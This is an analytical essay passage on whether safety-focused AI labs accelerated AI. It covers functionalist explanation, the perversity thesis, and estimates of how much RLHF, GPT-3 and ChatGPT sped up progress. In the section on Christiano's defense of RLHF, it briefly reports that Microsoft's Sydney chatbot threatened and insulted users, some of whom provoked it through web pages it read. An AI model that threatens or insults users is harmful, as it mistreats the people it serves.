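Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation, and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. He found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. The group included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, an industry-affiliated political group. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes critics who consider the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

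Johnston isn't neutral either. He runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and he signed the MisAnthropic Statement. But he reports evidence against his own suspicion, noting that several busy accounts had no known industry ties and that a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype.

The accusers also contradict one another about who is using whom. Some say the companies invented the fear to sell AI. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, says nearly the reverse. In his account, Coxon had long believed in AI doom, went to work for the labs, and then resigned publicly with help from an organized movement. He grants, however, that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt."

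## The objection that a harmful effect is not yet a function

Some critics say the companies invented the fear of AI, and others say fearful people infiltrated the companies. Both look at who gained and infer that the gain was the purpose. Philosophers of social science have distrusted this inference for decades, because most of an institution's many effects do not explain why it exists. A critic who calls an effect the institution's purpose or function needs to explain how that effect keeps the institution going. Critics of safety-motivated labs seldom do this, though they could for some of their charges.

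### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The best-known shortcut for inferring purpose from effect is Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), wrote this in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). He saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do "what it constantly fails to do."

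Beer meant this as a starting point for inquiry. Managers can defend a failing system indefinitely by repeating what it is supposed to achieve, and looking at the results first avoids that problem. His examples were half joking. He lived forty miles from a mainline railway station and had to take a small train with no smoking carriage, so he concluded that the railway's purpose was to discourage him from traveling and the train's was to stop him smoking. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they showed that observers attribute purposes to systems. A passenger who hated smoke would have attributed a different purpose to the train.

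Dash (2024), in *Systems*, used the slogan less modestly, advising readers to assume that "the machine is never broken." When American jails hold innocent people in terrible conditions because they can't afford bail, Dash argued, the system is working as designed. This advice is useful to people waiting for a repair that nobody in charge has a reason to make. But it treats what a system does as what somebody designed it to do, and a claim about design needs separate evidence. Applied to Anthropic, the rule would make the company a device for speeding up AI by definition, and no memo or testimony could count against that.

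Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025 with counterexamples in which a system's results differ from its purpose. A cancer hospital cures only two-thirds of its patients, but it tries to cure them all and falls short because cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian military is trying to win, but it is stuck in a long stalemate because Russia is trying to win too. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people.

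Each example has a counterpart in the AI dispute. A lab might fail to make AI safe because the problem is too hard, because its rivals undo its efforts, or because the models it studies also intensify the race. The buses are the closest comparison, but it is too favorable to the lab, since nobody set up the New York bus system to clean the air. A fairer parallel would be a bus company that environmentalists founded to cut emissions and that ended up raising them. Its managers would deserve harder questions than New York's, but the increase wouldn't prove that they had wanted it.

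In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the title uses the slogan's initials), Alexander answered about half a dozen different defenses of the slogan from his readers. The most popular was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed, but objected that using the slogan means asserting that the hidden purpose exists. He described a naive observer, who thinks every failing system is doing its best, and a paranoid one, who thinks the people at the top want it to fail. A balanced observer knows that systems fail because of hard trade-offs, special interests and other causes, usually in combination, and has to look closely to find out which. Alexander thought hardly anyone was naive anymore, so in practice the slogan mostly makes balanced people more paranoid.

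He also showed that giving up the ordinary idea of purpose makes an organization's behavior harder to predict. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israel out of the Iranian nuclear program. Someone who assumes it is trying to do so will correctly predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, one has no idea what it will do next. Similarly, a forecaster would do best to assume that Anthropic wants both speed and safety. One wouldn't expect it to hold back Mythos if it cared only about speed, or to buy so much computing power if it cared only about safety.

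The most persuasive defense came from a reader who argued that people who know a system's results and carry on with it have tacitly accepted them. This fits Anthropic, whose staff described the danger of acceleration in print in 2023 and kept building. But accepting a result differs from aiming at it. The doctor in de Zwart's chemotherapy example would switch at once to an equally good drug that spared the patient's hair. We can similarly ask whether a lab would take the benefits without the race if somebody offered them. An enforceable agreement among the leading labs to slow down would come close to such an offer, and Anthropic's response to one would be better evidence of its aims than its growth is.

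People who use the slogan also have to say which system they mean. When one reader blamed his government for deliberately raising house prices, Alexander replied that the same government probably had an affordable housing office, which might well make homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while many other forces made them more expensive. Similarly, the AI industry could be racing while one lab inside it made the race a little slower or safer. The race itself may also have no purpose. Alexander accepted that competitors can end up with a result none of them wants, as in a nuclear arms race, but he found it odd to say that two countries form a system whose purpose is to have an arms race.

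### What a system rewards

A former employee of Meta and Google proposed a better rule, that the purpose of a system is whatever it rewards people for doing. Meta said its mission was to connect the world, but by this account it judged employees on how long they kept users looking at screens and clicking on ads. Google's search team did reward people for making search useful, so the rule can also show that an organization is pursuing its stated purpose. Investigators can apply the rule by examining how companies evaluate and pay their staff, since companies keep written records of both.

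From what outsiders can see, Anthropic seems to reward both growth and safety work. Many employees own shares, so growth makes them richer whatever they work on. But the company has recently moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which suggests that safety work earns some credit. Its promotion criteria would be more informative than either fact.

Rewards can mislead too. A political party pays its fundraisers to bring in donations because it needs money to win power and power to change laws. Someone who looked only at the fundraisers' pay would conclude that the party exists to collect donations. The rule's author conceded that an organization can reward such intermediate steps and still pursue a larger goal, as long as it also rewards progress toward that goal or checks for harm along the way. So a lab could pay its sales staff purely for revenue and still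 be pursuing safety if it also rewarded somebody for stopping a dangerous sale.

One response to this proposal came close to the philosophers' answer. It used the writer Kevin Simler's idea that whatever lasts does so because something it does helps to renew it. Carrying passengers helps pay for next year's buses, but emitting carbon dioxide doesn't. The drivers' jobs might also help, if the drivers lobby to keep the system running. Unlike the slogan, this rule sorts an institution's effects by whether they help it survive. But its author acknowledged that it is easy to make up a story in which a bad effect secretly keeps an organization alive.

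### Hearts, pumps and sundials

In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed how much such stories leave out. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, reconstructed his argument, which begins with the heart. The heart circulates blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only circulation is its function. Hempel's reason was that circulation secures something the body needs in order to work properly. He then asked whether this explains why an animal has a heart. The explanation would have to go like this:

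1. The animal's body is working properly.
2. It can work properly only if its blood circulates.
3. If a heart were present, the blood would circulate.
4. Therefore a heart is present.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. The argument would be valid if the third step said that blood circulates *only* when a heart is present, but that step would be false, because artificial pumps can circulate blood too. Philosophers call such a pump a functional equivalent of the heart, meaning something else that does the same job.

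The same argument can be made with the AI industry in place of the body. The industry is thriving, it can thrive only if the public tolerates it, and safety research would make the public tolerate it. From this we can infer at most that something is winning the public's tolerance, not that safety research exists to do so. Lobbying, advertising or the usefulness of the products might win it just as well.

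The idea of functional equivalents also makes more precise the defenders' claim that somebody else would have built advanced AI anyway. If investors wanted a fast-moving lab and several groups could have supplied one, investor demand explains why some lab holds Anthropic's position, but not why Anthropic does. Critics who stress investors' eagerness for speed therefore weaken their own case that one group of founders made the difference.

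Cummins thought that ruling out functional equivalents would not solve the problem. Even if the heart were the only possible pump, he argued, its pumping would not be the reason it is there. One can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. He made an exception for things that people put in place deliberately. The pointer of a sundial is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow.

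But suppose the pointer is a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. It works as a sundial, but telling the time is not why it is there. Cummins holds that scientists use functions to explain how a larger system works, so the heart's beating explains the circulation, rather than the other way around.

Companies can use safety research to reassure customers and lawmakers even if nobody does the research for that reason. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025), a paper for sociologists, distinguishes role functions from proper functions. A role function is a thing's contribution to a particular task or system, such as a knife's when someone uses it to tighten a screw. A proper function explains why the thing is there at all. To claim one, a writer has to describe a history in which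 things of that kind survived or spread because of the effect in question. A critic who says that safety research reassures investors is claiming only a role function. To claim that the research survives *because* it reassures them, the critic has to describe such a history.

### Cohen's laws and Elster's mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought functional explanations could be sound even before anyone knew the history. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he defended Marx's view that economic institutions exist because they help production to develop. He called this a consequence explanation, which explains a thing by its tendency to have a certain effect. Because the tendency exists before the thing does, nothing has to act backward in time. He based such explanations on consequence laws, which have roughly this form:

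(E → F) → E

A functional explanation has the form "if an event of type E would bring about an event of type F, then an event of type E occurs." For instance, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help birds fly. Cohen argued that we can have good evidence for such an explanation without knowing how it works. We would check many cases to see whether E occurs where it would lead to F and is absent where it wouldn't. Naturalists had reason to believe that animals have useful organs because the organs are useful, well before Darwin explained how.

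A possible consequence law about AI is that companies set up safety teams whenever doing so would help them raise money. One could test it by comparing companies whose investors care about safety with those whose investors don't.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected that a pattern of this kind can be misleading, because two things may go together when a third causes both. Large, famous labs probably have the most to gain from a reputation for safety, and governments also press them hardest to adopt safety policies. Safety teams could therefore be found at the labs that profit from them, even if the profit isn't why the teams exist. Elster wanted to see a mechanism linking the benefit to the practice. He accepted functional explanation in biology because natural selection provides such a mechanism: animals with useful traits leave more offspring. He thought social scientists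 could rarely point to anything comparable.

Cohen had suggested several mechanisms through which a social feature's benefits might explain why it exists. Somebody may see the benefit and act to get it. Organizations may differ by chance, and competition may weed out those that lack a useful feature. An organization may adapt gradually through experience. Or people may deceive themselves, adopting a belief because it suits them while sincerely thinking they hold it for other reasons. Cohen and Elster disagreed mainly about whether an explanation has any value before someone has found the mechanism. For AI labs, Elster's demand for a mechanism is more practical, because Cohen's method needs many independent cases, and the few safety-motivated frontier labs have hired from and copied one another.

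Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) lists what a functional explanation has to show. Let X be an institution or pattern of behavior, Y an effect, and Z a group of people. Then Y's benefit to Z explains X only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The people in Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
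5. Y maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

Merton had already required a latent function to be unintended and unrecognized. Elster's list adds the feedback loop and separates the people who produce an institution from the people who benefit from it. These two groups may know very different things.

Tax codes show why the recognition condition matters. Legislators write a complicated code without meaning to help anyone sell tax software. The complexity benefits firms that prepare people's returns, and those firms then resist attempts to simplify the code. This is a feedback loop, since the beneficiaries help preserve the complexity that benefits them. But the firms know what they are defending, so the recognition condition fails. Their lobbying is part of why the code stays complicated, and explaining that doesn't require a latent function.

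### A frontier lab and its investors

For a safety-motivated frontier lab, let X be its work on frontier models and Z its investors. Critics usually call the effect acceleration, which could mean that the lab's own models improve quickly or that the whole industry moves faster. Elster's conditions give different results for these two effects.

| Elster's condition | Y = the lab's own models improve quickly | Y = the whole industry moves faster |
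| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's work causes it | Holds | Disputed |
| It benefits the investors | Holds | Unclear, since it also strengthens rivals |
| The lab does not intend it | Fails | Holds, if Anthropic's 2023 essay was sincere |
| The investors do not recognize it or its cause | Fails | Doubtful, since the company and its critics discuss it openly |
| It sustains the lab through the investors | Holds | Weak at best |

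The loop for the lab's own models is strong. A better model attracts customers, and their payments attract investors, whose money buys the computing power for the next model. Anthropic's share sale was one very large example of this loop. But none of it is latent, because the investors who answered Anthropic's 2023 pitch for a far more capable model knew what they were paying for. Their intentions and the company's explain how they behaved.

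This conclusion doesn't clear anyone of blame. The loop remains, as does the harm, if there is any, and people who know what they are paying for have less excuse than people who don't. But they intend to get a better product and a profit, which is very different from intending a catastrophe and somewhat different from intending a race.

Critics object mainly to a faster race across the industry, but the feedback from that effect is hard to find. If Google speeds up in response to Anthropic, Anthropic faces a stronger competitor and doesn't earn more money as a result. The faster race could be like the buses' carbon dioxide, which does real damage but doesn't explain why the service keeps running. Excitement about AI in general may raise the value of every lab, which could create some feedback through the stock market, but it would be much weaker than the loop through the lab's own sales.

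The industry-wide effect is a better candidate for a function if Z is the lab's staff. A closer race makes a careful lab seem more necessary, which gives worried people a reason to join and stay. Their work makes the lab more competitive, and its rivals respond by speeding up, which makes the careful lab seem even more necessary. The founders didn't want this. The staff benefit from a sense of purpose and from their shares, though they would also suffer in any catastrophe. If they blame the race on rivals' recklessness, they may not notice their own lab's part in it. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's incentive to think badly of its competitors describes much of this loop and relies on self-deception, the last mechanism Cohen suggested.

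The weak point in the argument is the claim that the staff don't recognize the loop. Anthropic discussed the general danger in 2023, and Zarkesh and Coxon both came to think that the company was making the race worse. Both quit, as one would expect if the loop depends on people not seeing it. But two departures from a company of 5,300 are little evidence, and other employees may see the same thing and still think it right to stay.

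Selection could also produce a loop without any self-deception. Suppose several groups of worried founders start labs, some more cautious than others. The most cautious can't raise enough for the next generation of models and fall behind, so after some years the safety-motivated labs at the frontier are all fast ones, though no founder has changed his mind. Elster thought economists' account of competition had the right form for a functional explanation, because the market in that account removes firms whose habits happen to lose money. But selection needs many competitors and many failures, and the three labs in this dispute have all survived. Investors who refuse to fund a slow lab also tend to know why, so intention is again part of the explanation.

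Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa would be less strict than Elster on this last point. They hold that decision makers' intentions play a large part in many histories of selection but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a proper function. On their account, a lab could survive because it is fast even if investors chose it for that reason. Speed would then have a function, but not a latent one. The disagreement is partly about words, and either way a critic needs a record showing that money went to fast labs and away from slow ones.

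### A safety nonprofit and its credibility

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still needs something to keep it going. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied scientists in a laboratory, described a "cycle of credibility." As Ylikoski explains in *Interest explanation in action*, researchers turn their results into publications, which bring recognition. Recognition brings funding, instruments and able students, which produce more results. People need reputation, like money, whatever their ultimate goals. A scientist who cares only about truth has to earn a reputation just as much as one who wants a good salary, so we can't infer anyone's motives from the cycle.

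An evaluator such as METR depends on a similar cycle. Good tests earn it a reputation, which brings grants, recruits and invitations to test more models. Everyone involved understands this cycle and most of them want it, so the cycle has no latent function. It isn't obviously harmful either.

An evaluator's testing could do harm by reassuring a lab's customers and regulators. That reassurance, if it exists, benefits the labs, and the evaluator doesn't intend it. The labs also control access to their unreleased models, which the evaluator needs to do its work. A feedback loop would therefore exist if labs kept granting access because the testing reassures people. But a lab that lists its outside testers among its voluntary commitments, as Anthropic does, presumably knows that naming them helps. If it grants access partly for that reason, the lab's own intention explains the arrangement, even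 if the evaluator never thinks about it.

All five conditions could hold in a less calculated way. A lab might keep inviting the evaluators it finds pleasant to work with and stop inviting those it finds tiresome. If the pleasant ones also tend to write milder reports, then after several years most of the evaluators still working with labs would be reassuring, and neither they nor the labs would have to notice why. METR's experience so far counts a little against this, since METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own pace and still has staff inside the company.

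A cruder accusation is that safety nonprofits need AI to be dangerous and so have an interest in keeping it dangerous. Alexander answered a general form of this argument, which one of his readers called Pournelle's Iron Law, by asking whether fires would become rarer if a city abolished its fire department. He thought drug abuse continues because fentanyl is extremely addictive, not because the doctors who treat it want more patients. His examples don't prove that the accusation is always false, but they show how much it assumes. Donors may well give more to AI safety as AI looks more dangerous, but they would do so whoever had caused the danger, so the critic still has to show that the nonprofit's own work added to it.

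Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a better target, because the money helped to build a frontier lab. If the grant brought dangerous AI closer, that would be a harmful effect of a safety funder's work, but on Elster's conditions it would not explain why the funder exists. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied the money and didn't need AI to become more dangerous to keep giving, so no feedback loop sustained the harm, even if it was large.

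### The perversity thesis

Critics who say the labs worsen the danger they meant to reduce are also making an old kind of argument, one that people tend to overuse, according to the economist Albert Hirschman. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. Opponents kept predicting that each reform would produce the opposite of what the reformers wanted. A revolution for liberty would end in tyranny, and aid to the poor would create more poverty. Hirschman called this the perversity thesis. He accepted that perverse effects occur, but thought people claim them much more often than the facts justify. The argument appeals to critics partly because it lets them endorse the reformers' goal while dismissing everything the reformers do to reach it.

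Both sides of the AI dispute use the perversity thesis. Critics say that people who founded labs to make AI safe made it more dangerous. Defenders say that if a careful lab stopped on its own, it would hand the lead to someone worse, so caution would increase the danger. Petti's essay for *Reason* claims in its title that the safety movement is making AI less safe. Because opposite sides can use the thesis so easily, it doesn't show which of them is right.

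Defenders often add the futility thesis by saying that advanced AI is coming whatever any one lab does. Hirschman noticed that this thesis fits badly with the other, because under one, an action has large effects, and under the other, it has none. Defenders can be consistent by saying that one lab's withdrawal would change who builds powerful AI but not when it arrives. They then need evidence for both claims, and evidence that others are close behind supports only the claim about timing.

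Some perverse effects are nonetheless real. A good argument for one, unlike the stock version, describes each step from the action to the harm so that others can check it. Andrej Karpathy's 2018 warning that OpenAI's publications might help Google was an argument of this kind. One could look for signs that Google had copied the work, and OpenAI could have responded by publishing less.

Karpathy's warning would not establish that OpenAI had made AI more dangerous overall. The harm would also have to exceed the good that OpenAI did, since a reform that loses a third of its benefit to side effects is still worth having. Ellen details the steps in his case against Anthropic, but he makes little attempt at this comparison because he largely discounts the company's safety research. Zarkesh does better in his letter, where he lists the company's achievements before judging its net effect, though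 he doesn't measure either side.

An analyst must also compare an organization's effects with what would otherwise have happened, rather than with what the founders hoped for. A critic who thinks Anthropic made the race worse has to apply the same test to their own proposal, whether that is a ban, a boycott or a different lab. Whether anyone can meet this standard for a frontier lab depends heavily on how much later the technology would have arrived without that lab.

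## How much sooner the technology arrived

Estimates of how much sooner advanced AI arrived because of safety-motivated people range from a few days to about five years. They measure counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrived than it would have without a given person, lab or piece of work. Every estimate depends on a guess about what Google, Meta and others would have done otherwise. The people making the estimates also imagine removing different things from history, and removing one researcher's work on one technique is a much smaller change than removing OpenAI.

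### Who built the path to ChatGPT

The research behind RLHF came mostly from people worried about safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later served as a trustee of Anthropic, first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it to OpenAI in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In the version they published that June, a person watches two short clips of an AI agent's behavior and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the agent practices until that model scores it highly. Agents trained this way learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, although people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

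Christiano expected most workable alignment plans to involve people judging an AI's actions. He wanted the simplest version running so researchers could find out where it failed. His coauthors included Tom Brown, later a founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who later joined it. Remmelt Ellen points out that their opening paragraph also made a commercially attractive promise to make human oversight cheap enough to use on the best systems of the day.

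Motives were more mixed in the work on language models. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network that these models use. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher whose work was unrelated to alignment, created GPT-1 by training a transformer to predict the next word of a text. Amodei became interested because RLHF needed a model that people could talk to about their values. Radford collected a larger dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained bigger and bigger models, ending in 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

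Jared Kaplan led the project that turned this experience into the scaling laws paper of January 2020, which four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote. The paper related a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of its training data and the computing power used to train it. Each time a developer multiplies one of these by ten, prediction errors fall by about the same proportion, as long as the other two increase enough to match. OpenAI published these findings, which were valuable to a company deciding whether to spend a hundred times as much on a model.

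Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Karen Hao reports that some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but hold back the release to give itself time to make the model safe. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him, each for his own reasons. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which Amodei hadn't intended.

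| Work | Safety-motivated contributors | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF paper, 2017 | Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Leike | Few with a known different motive |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Amodei and his safety researchers trained the larger models | Radford began the line of work and built the dataset |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Kaplan, Amodei, Brown, Sam McCandlish | Other OpenAI researchers |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Amodei pressed for the size; Brown was first author | Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported it; Microsoft supplied the computer |
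| ChatGPT, 2022 | Earlier RLHF work by Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Leike's teams | OpenAI's leaders chose to release it |

Christiano and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, had built it. People disagree about whether safety motivated Schulman. Christiano thought he wanted to make useful things and would have built something equally good without RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Schulman cared about safety and might have declined the work if somebody had convinced him that it would speed up the industry.

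### Whether anyone else was about to scale

Hao and Ellen argue that nobody else was ready to do what OpenAI did. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red." Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their managers weren't interested. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu started language projects but treated them as additions to their existing research. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for so vague a goal. Hao came to believe that no other team in Silicon Valley could have either.

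Ellen adds that money for scaling depended on the models. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, and Bill Gates was the holdout. In April a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarize documents and, to some extent, answer questions. The demonstration swayed him just enough. Ellen thinks that without the money, OpenAI might have run out of computing power before GPT-3. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

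This history shows convincingly that executives waited, but it is weaker evidence about how long they would have gone on waiting. Google had trained large language models of its own, including LaMDA and PaLM, before ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind gave language models more resources after GPT-3. Both facts count against the idea that only ChatGPT could have moved Google, but both come after GPT-3, so they can't show what Google would have done if nobody had built GPT-3 either. (Even DeepMind's change of course had help from the safety community. Irving had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 with a memo arguing for scaling language models.)

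*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Hassabis or Altman and nobody took artificial general intelligence seriously. In it, most people first notice language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025, about two and a half years later than they did in reality. The models take over help desks and procurement offices with little hype and no discussion of catastrophe. The author stresses that this is fiction, but it is a useful reminder that a world without the founders would also lack their warnings about catastrophe.

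### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano defended his work in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF contributed little to AI companies' revenue at the time, and that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that would put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

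Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become the most successful AI product ever. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free, had a chat window, and ran on a better model than the original GPT-3. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, but he expected them to find out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

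Two comparisons suggest different answers about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, but neither isolates RLHF well enough to settle the question. Christiano had seen tests in which a model OpenAI released with RLHF training was only modestly better than an earlier release trained on highly rated examples. Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. He took it to be a model trained without RLHF, and thought its behavior made it unsellable. But that account of its training was another commenter's guess, and earlier models without RLHF hadn't shown some of Sydney's faults, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Sydney could also read web pages, which users filled with text meant to provoke it. Habryka was probably right that a company cares more about a chatbot's worst answers, which ordinary tests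 tend to miss, than about its average ones.

Habryka also objected that researchers had argued both that their RLHF work made a difference to safety and that it would have happened without them. The two claims are compatible if the work made things happen sooner, as Christiano said most science does. But then an assessment has to count the harms of the head start as well as its benefits. If RLHF arrived a year early, alignment researchers had an extra year to build on it, and so did companies building commercial products.

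Two of Christiano's concessions matter more than his defense of RLHF. He had expected more ambitious safety methods built on RLHF to start working on smaller models, and was wrong about the size by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models, rather than RLHF. He and Ellen are closer on that point than their conclusions suggest.

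### From two weeks to two years

Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by Google and Microsoft. Another commenter thought the large companies could spend only about $50 billion combined that year, because for four companies to spend that much each, every one of them would have to hire some 55,000 people.

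On Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano accepted that figure. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly toward advanced AI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

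Neither of them wrote out a formula, but a simple one comes close to Christiano's numbers:

head start = D × ((1 + s)^e − 1)

Here D is how long the extra investment lasts, s is its size as a share of what people would have invested anyway, and e measures how strongly research speed responds to money. If e were 1, doubling the money would double the speed. The table assumes e = 0.5, so doubling the money makes research about 41 percent faster. The head start is given in weeks or years of progress at the pace research would have had without the extra investment.

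| Extra investment | How long it lasts | Head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1 year | Half a week |
| 5 percent | 1 year | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 percent | 2 years | 2.6 weeks |
| 20 percent | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 20 percent | 5 years | 25 weeks |
| 100 percent | 15 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 100 percent | 5 years | 2 years |

The 20 percent rows use the other commenter's total, since $10 billion is a fifth of $50 billion. That change alone makes the effect four to ten times as large. Habryka's multiplier has a similar effect. Counting $10 billion as $30 billion to $50 billion gives 1.5 to 6 weeks for a single year's spending, and the rest of his estimate has to come from knock-on effects. Raising e matters less, because setting it to 1 only about doubles the smaller figures.

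How much sooner the technology arrived depends most on how long the investment boom would have been delayed without ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT doubled investment, but GPT-4 would have set off the same boom when it came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks later. Releasing ChatGPT then brought the technology forward by only six weeks. If nothing else would have set off a comparable boom for five years, the same doubling brought it forward by two years. Christiano's estimate of weeks and Ellen's estimate of years can therefore come from the same arithmetic, with different guesses about when something else would have set off the boom.

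GPT-4 is a fair replacement for ChatGPT when asking whether OpenAI should have released a chatbot that November, but not when asking whether anyone should have founded OpenAI, because OpenAI built both. Christiano was mostly answering the first question and Ellen the second.

#### Whether small head starts grow

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 reply to Christiano, argues that small early gains compound. AI progress looks roughly exponential until a line of research runs out, so a slight early push could make a much larger difference later and bring the first lethal system significantly closer. A graph of two rising curves illustrates the argument.

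A commenter pointed out that the "small" push on the graph moved the field ahead by a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. He also objected to the mathematics. Suppose capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself, dC/dt = kC. If somebody moves the field ahead by two weeks' worth of progress, every later level arrives two weeks sooner. That lead stays at two weeks even as the difference in capability between the worlds with and without the push grows. The same holds for any process in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

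The commenter's objection is correct for a single push, but it doesn't cover an event that changes the rate of growth, k, by bringing in investors, rivals or recruits who stay. Many people thought ChatGPT did that, so the argument again depends on how long the extra investment would last and who else would have attracted it.

#### The range of estimates

| What is removed from history | Estimated acceleration | Who guessed |
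| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |
| Anthropic, judged in mid-2023 | 3 to 5 months | A critic in an online debate |
| OpenAI | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | Ellen |
| The safety community's whole influence on AI | Under 4 years, or about 5 | Two participants in another debate |

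The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on the critic's belief that OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a close competitor. A supporter of careful labs answered that releasing a product some months early is very different from reaching powerful AI some months early. If OpenAI had held its chatbot back, its researchers would have kept working, and policymakers would have started paying attention later too. The same objection applies to Ellen's figure, which is about a chatbot. He would probably reply that the chatbot brought in the money.

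None of these people measured anything, and several called their own numbers wild guesses. The estimates for the whole community are especially rough. In that debate, one person gave only about a 3 percent chance that the community had brought AI forward by more than a decade, because within that time chips would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try.

### Spare chips and sudden jumps

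Even a large acceleration might have been worth it if it made progress steadier. A hardware overhang builds up when chips improve but AI developers don't make full use of them. Somebody who discovers how to use the chips can then make a huge leap, leaving the world little time to react. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF or slowing down scaling would only have stored up progress for a later leap. Developers who started later would start from a lower level of spending and could raise it faster, so he preferred a world in which training a transformative model costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he valued time with such systems more than time spent waiting for them.

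Altman made a similar argument for OpenAI, writing that an early start with a slow takeoff seemed the safest combination. A related argument is that OpenAI sped up the arrival of language models more than that of powerful AI. If language models were always going to come first, their early arrival gave researchers more time to study something resembling the eventual danger. On that view, bringing powerful AI forward by two years could even be good for safety, provided that language models came five years early.

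Ellen replied that using more chips leads manufacturers to produce more. Microsoft built new data centers for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production to fill them. When chips ran short, Altman asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in making more. Ellen also noticed that somebody racing recklessly could use the overhang argument just as well as somebody trying to be careful.

Chips would have kept improving without ChatGPT, because people would still have bought graphics cards for video games. The overhang argument depends on this improvement. Ellen's reply concerns the additional chips that AI companies paid for, and that spending now includes Anthropic's computing deals, worth $500 billion. One defender of the labs accepted that the boom had made AI chips arrive sooner, but still thought an earlier start meant a slower takeoff. This could be right. A late starter would have fewer chips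 than the boom has produced but more than GPT-3's developers had, and nobody in the exchange estimated either difference.

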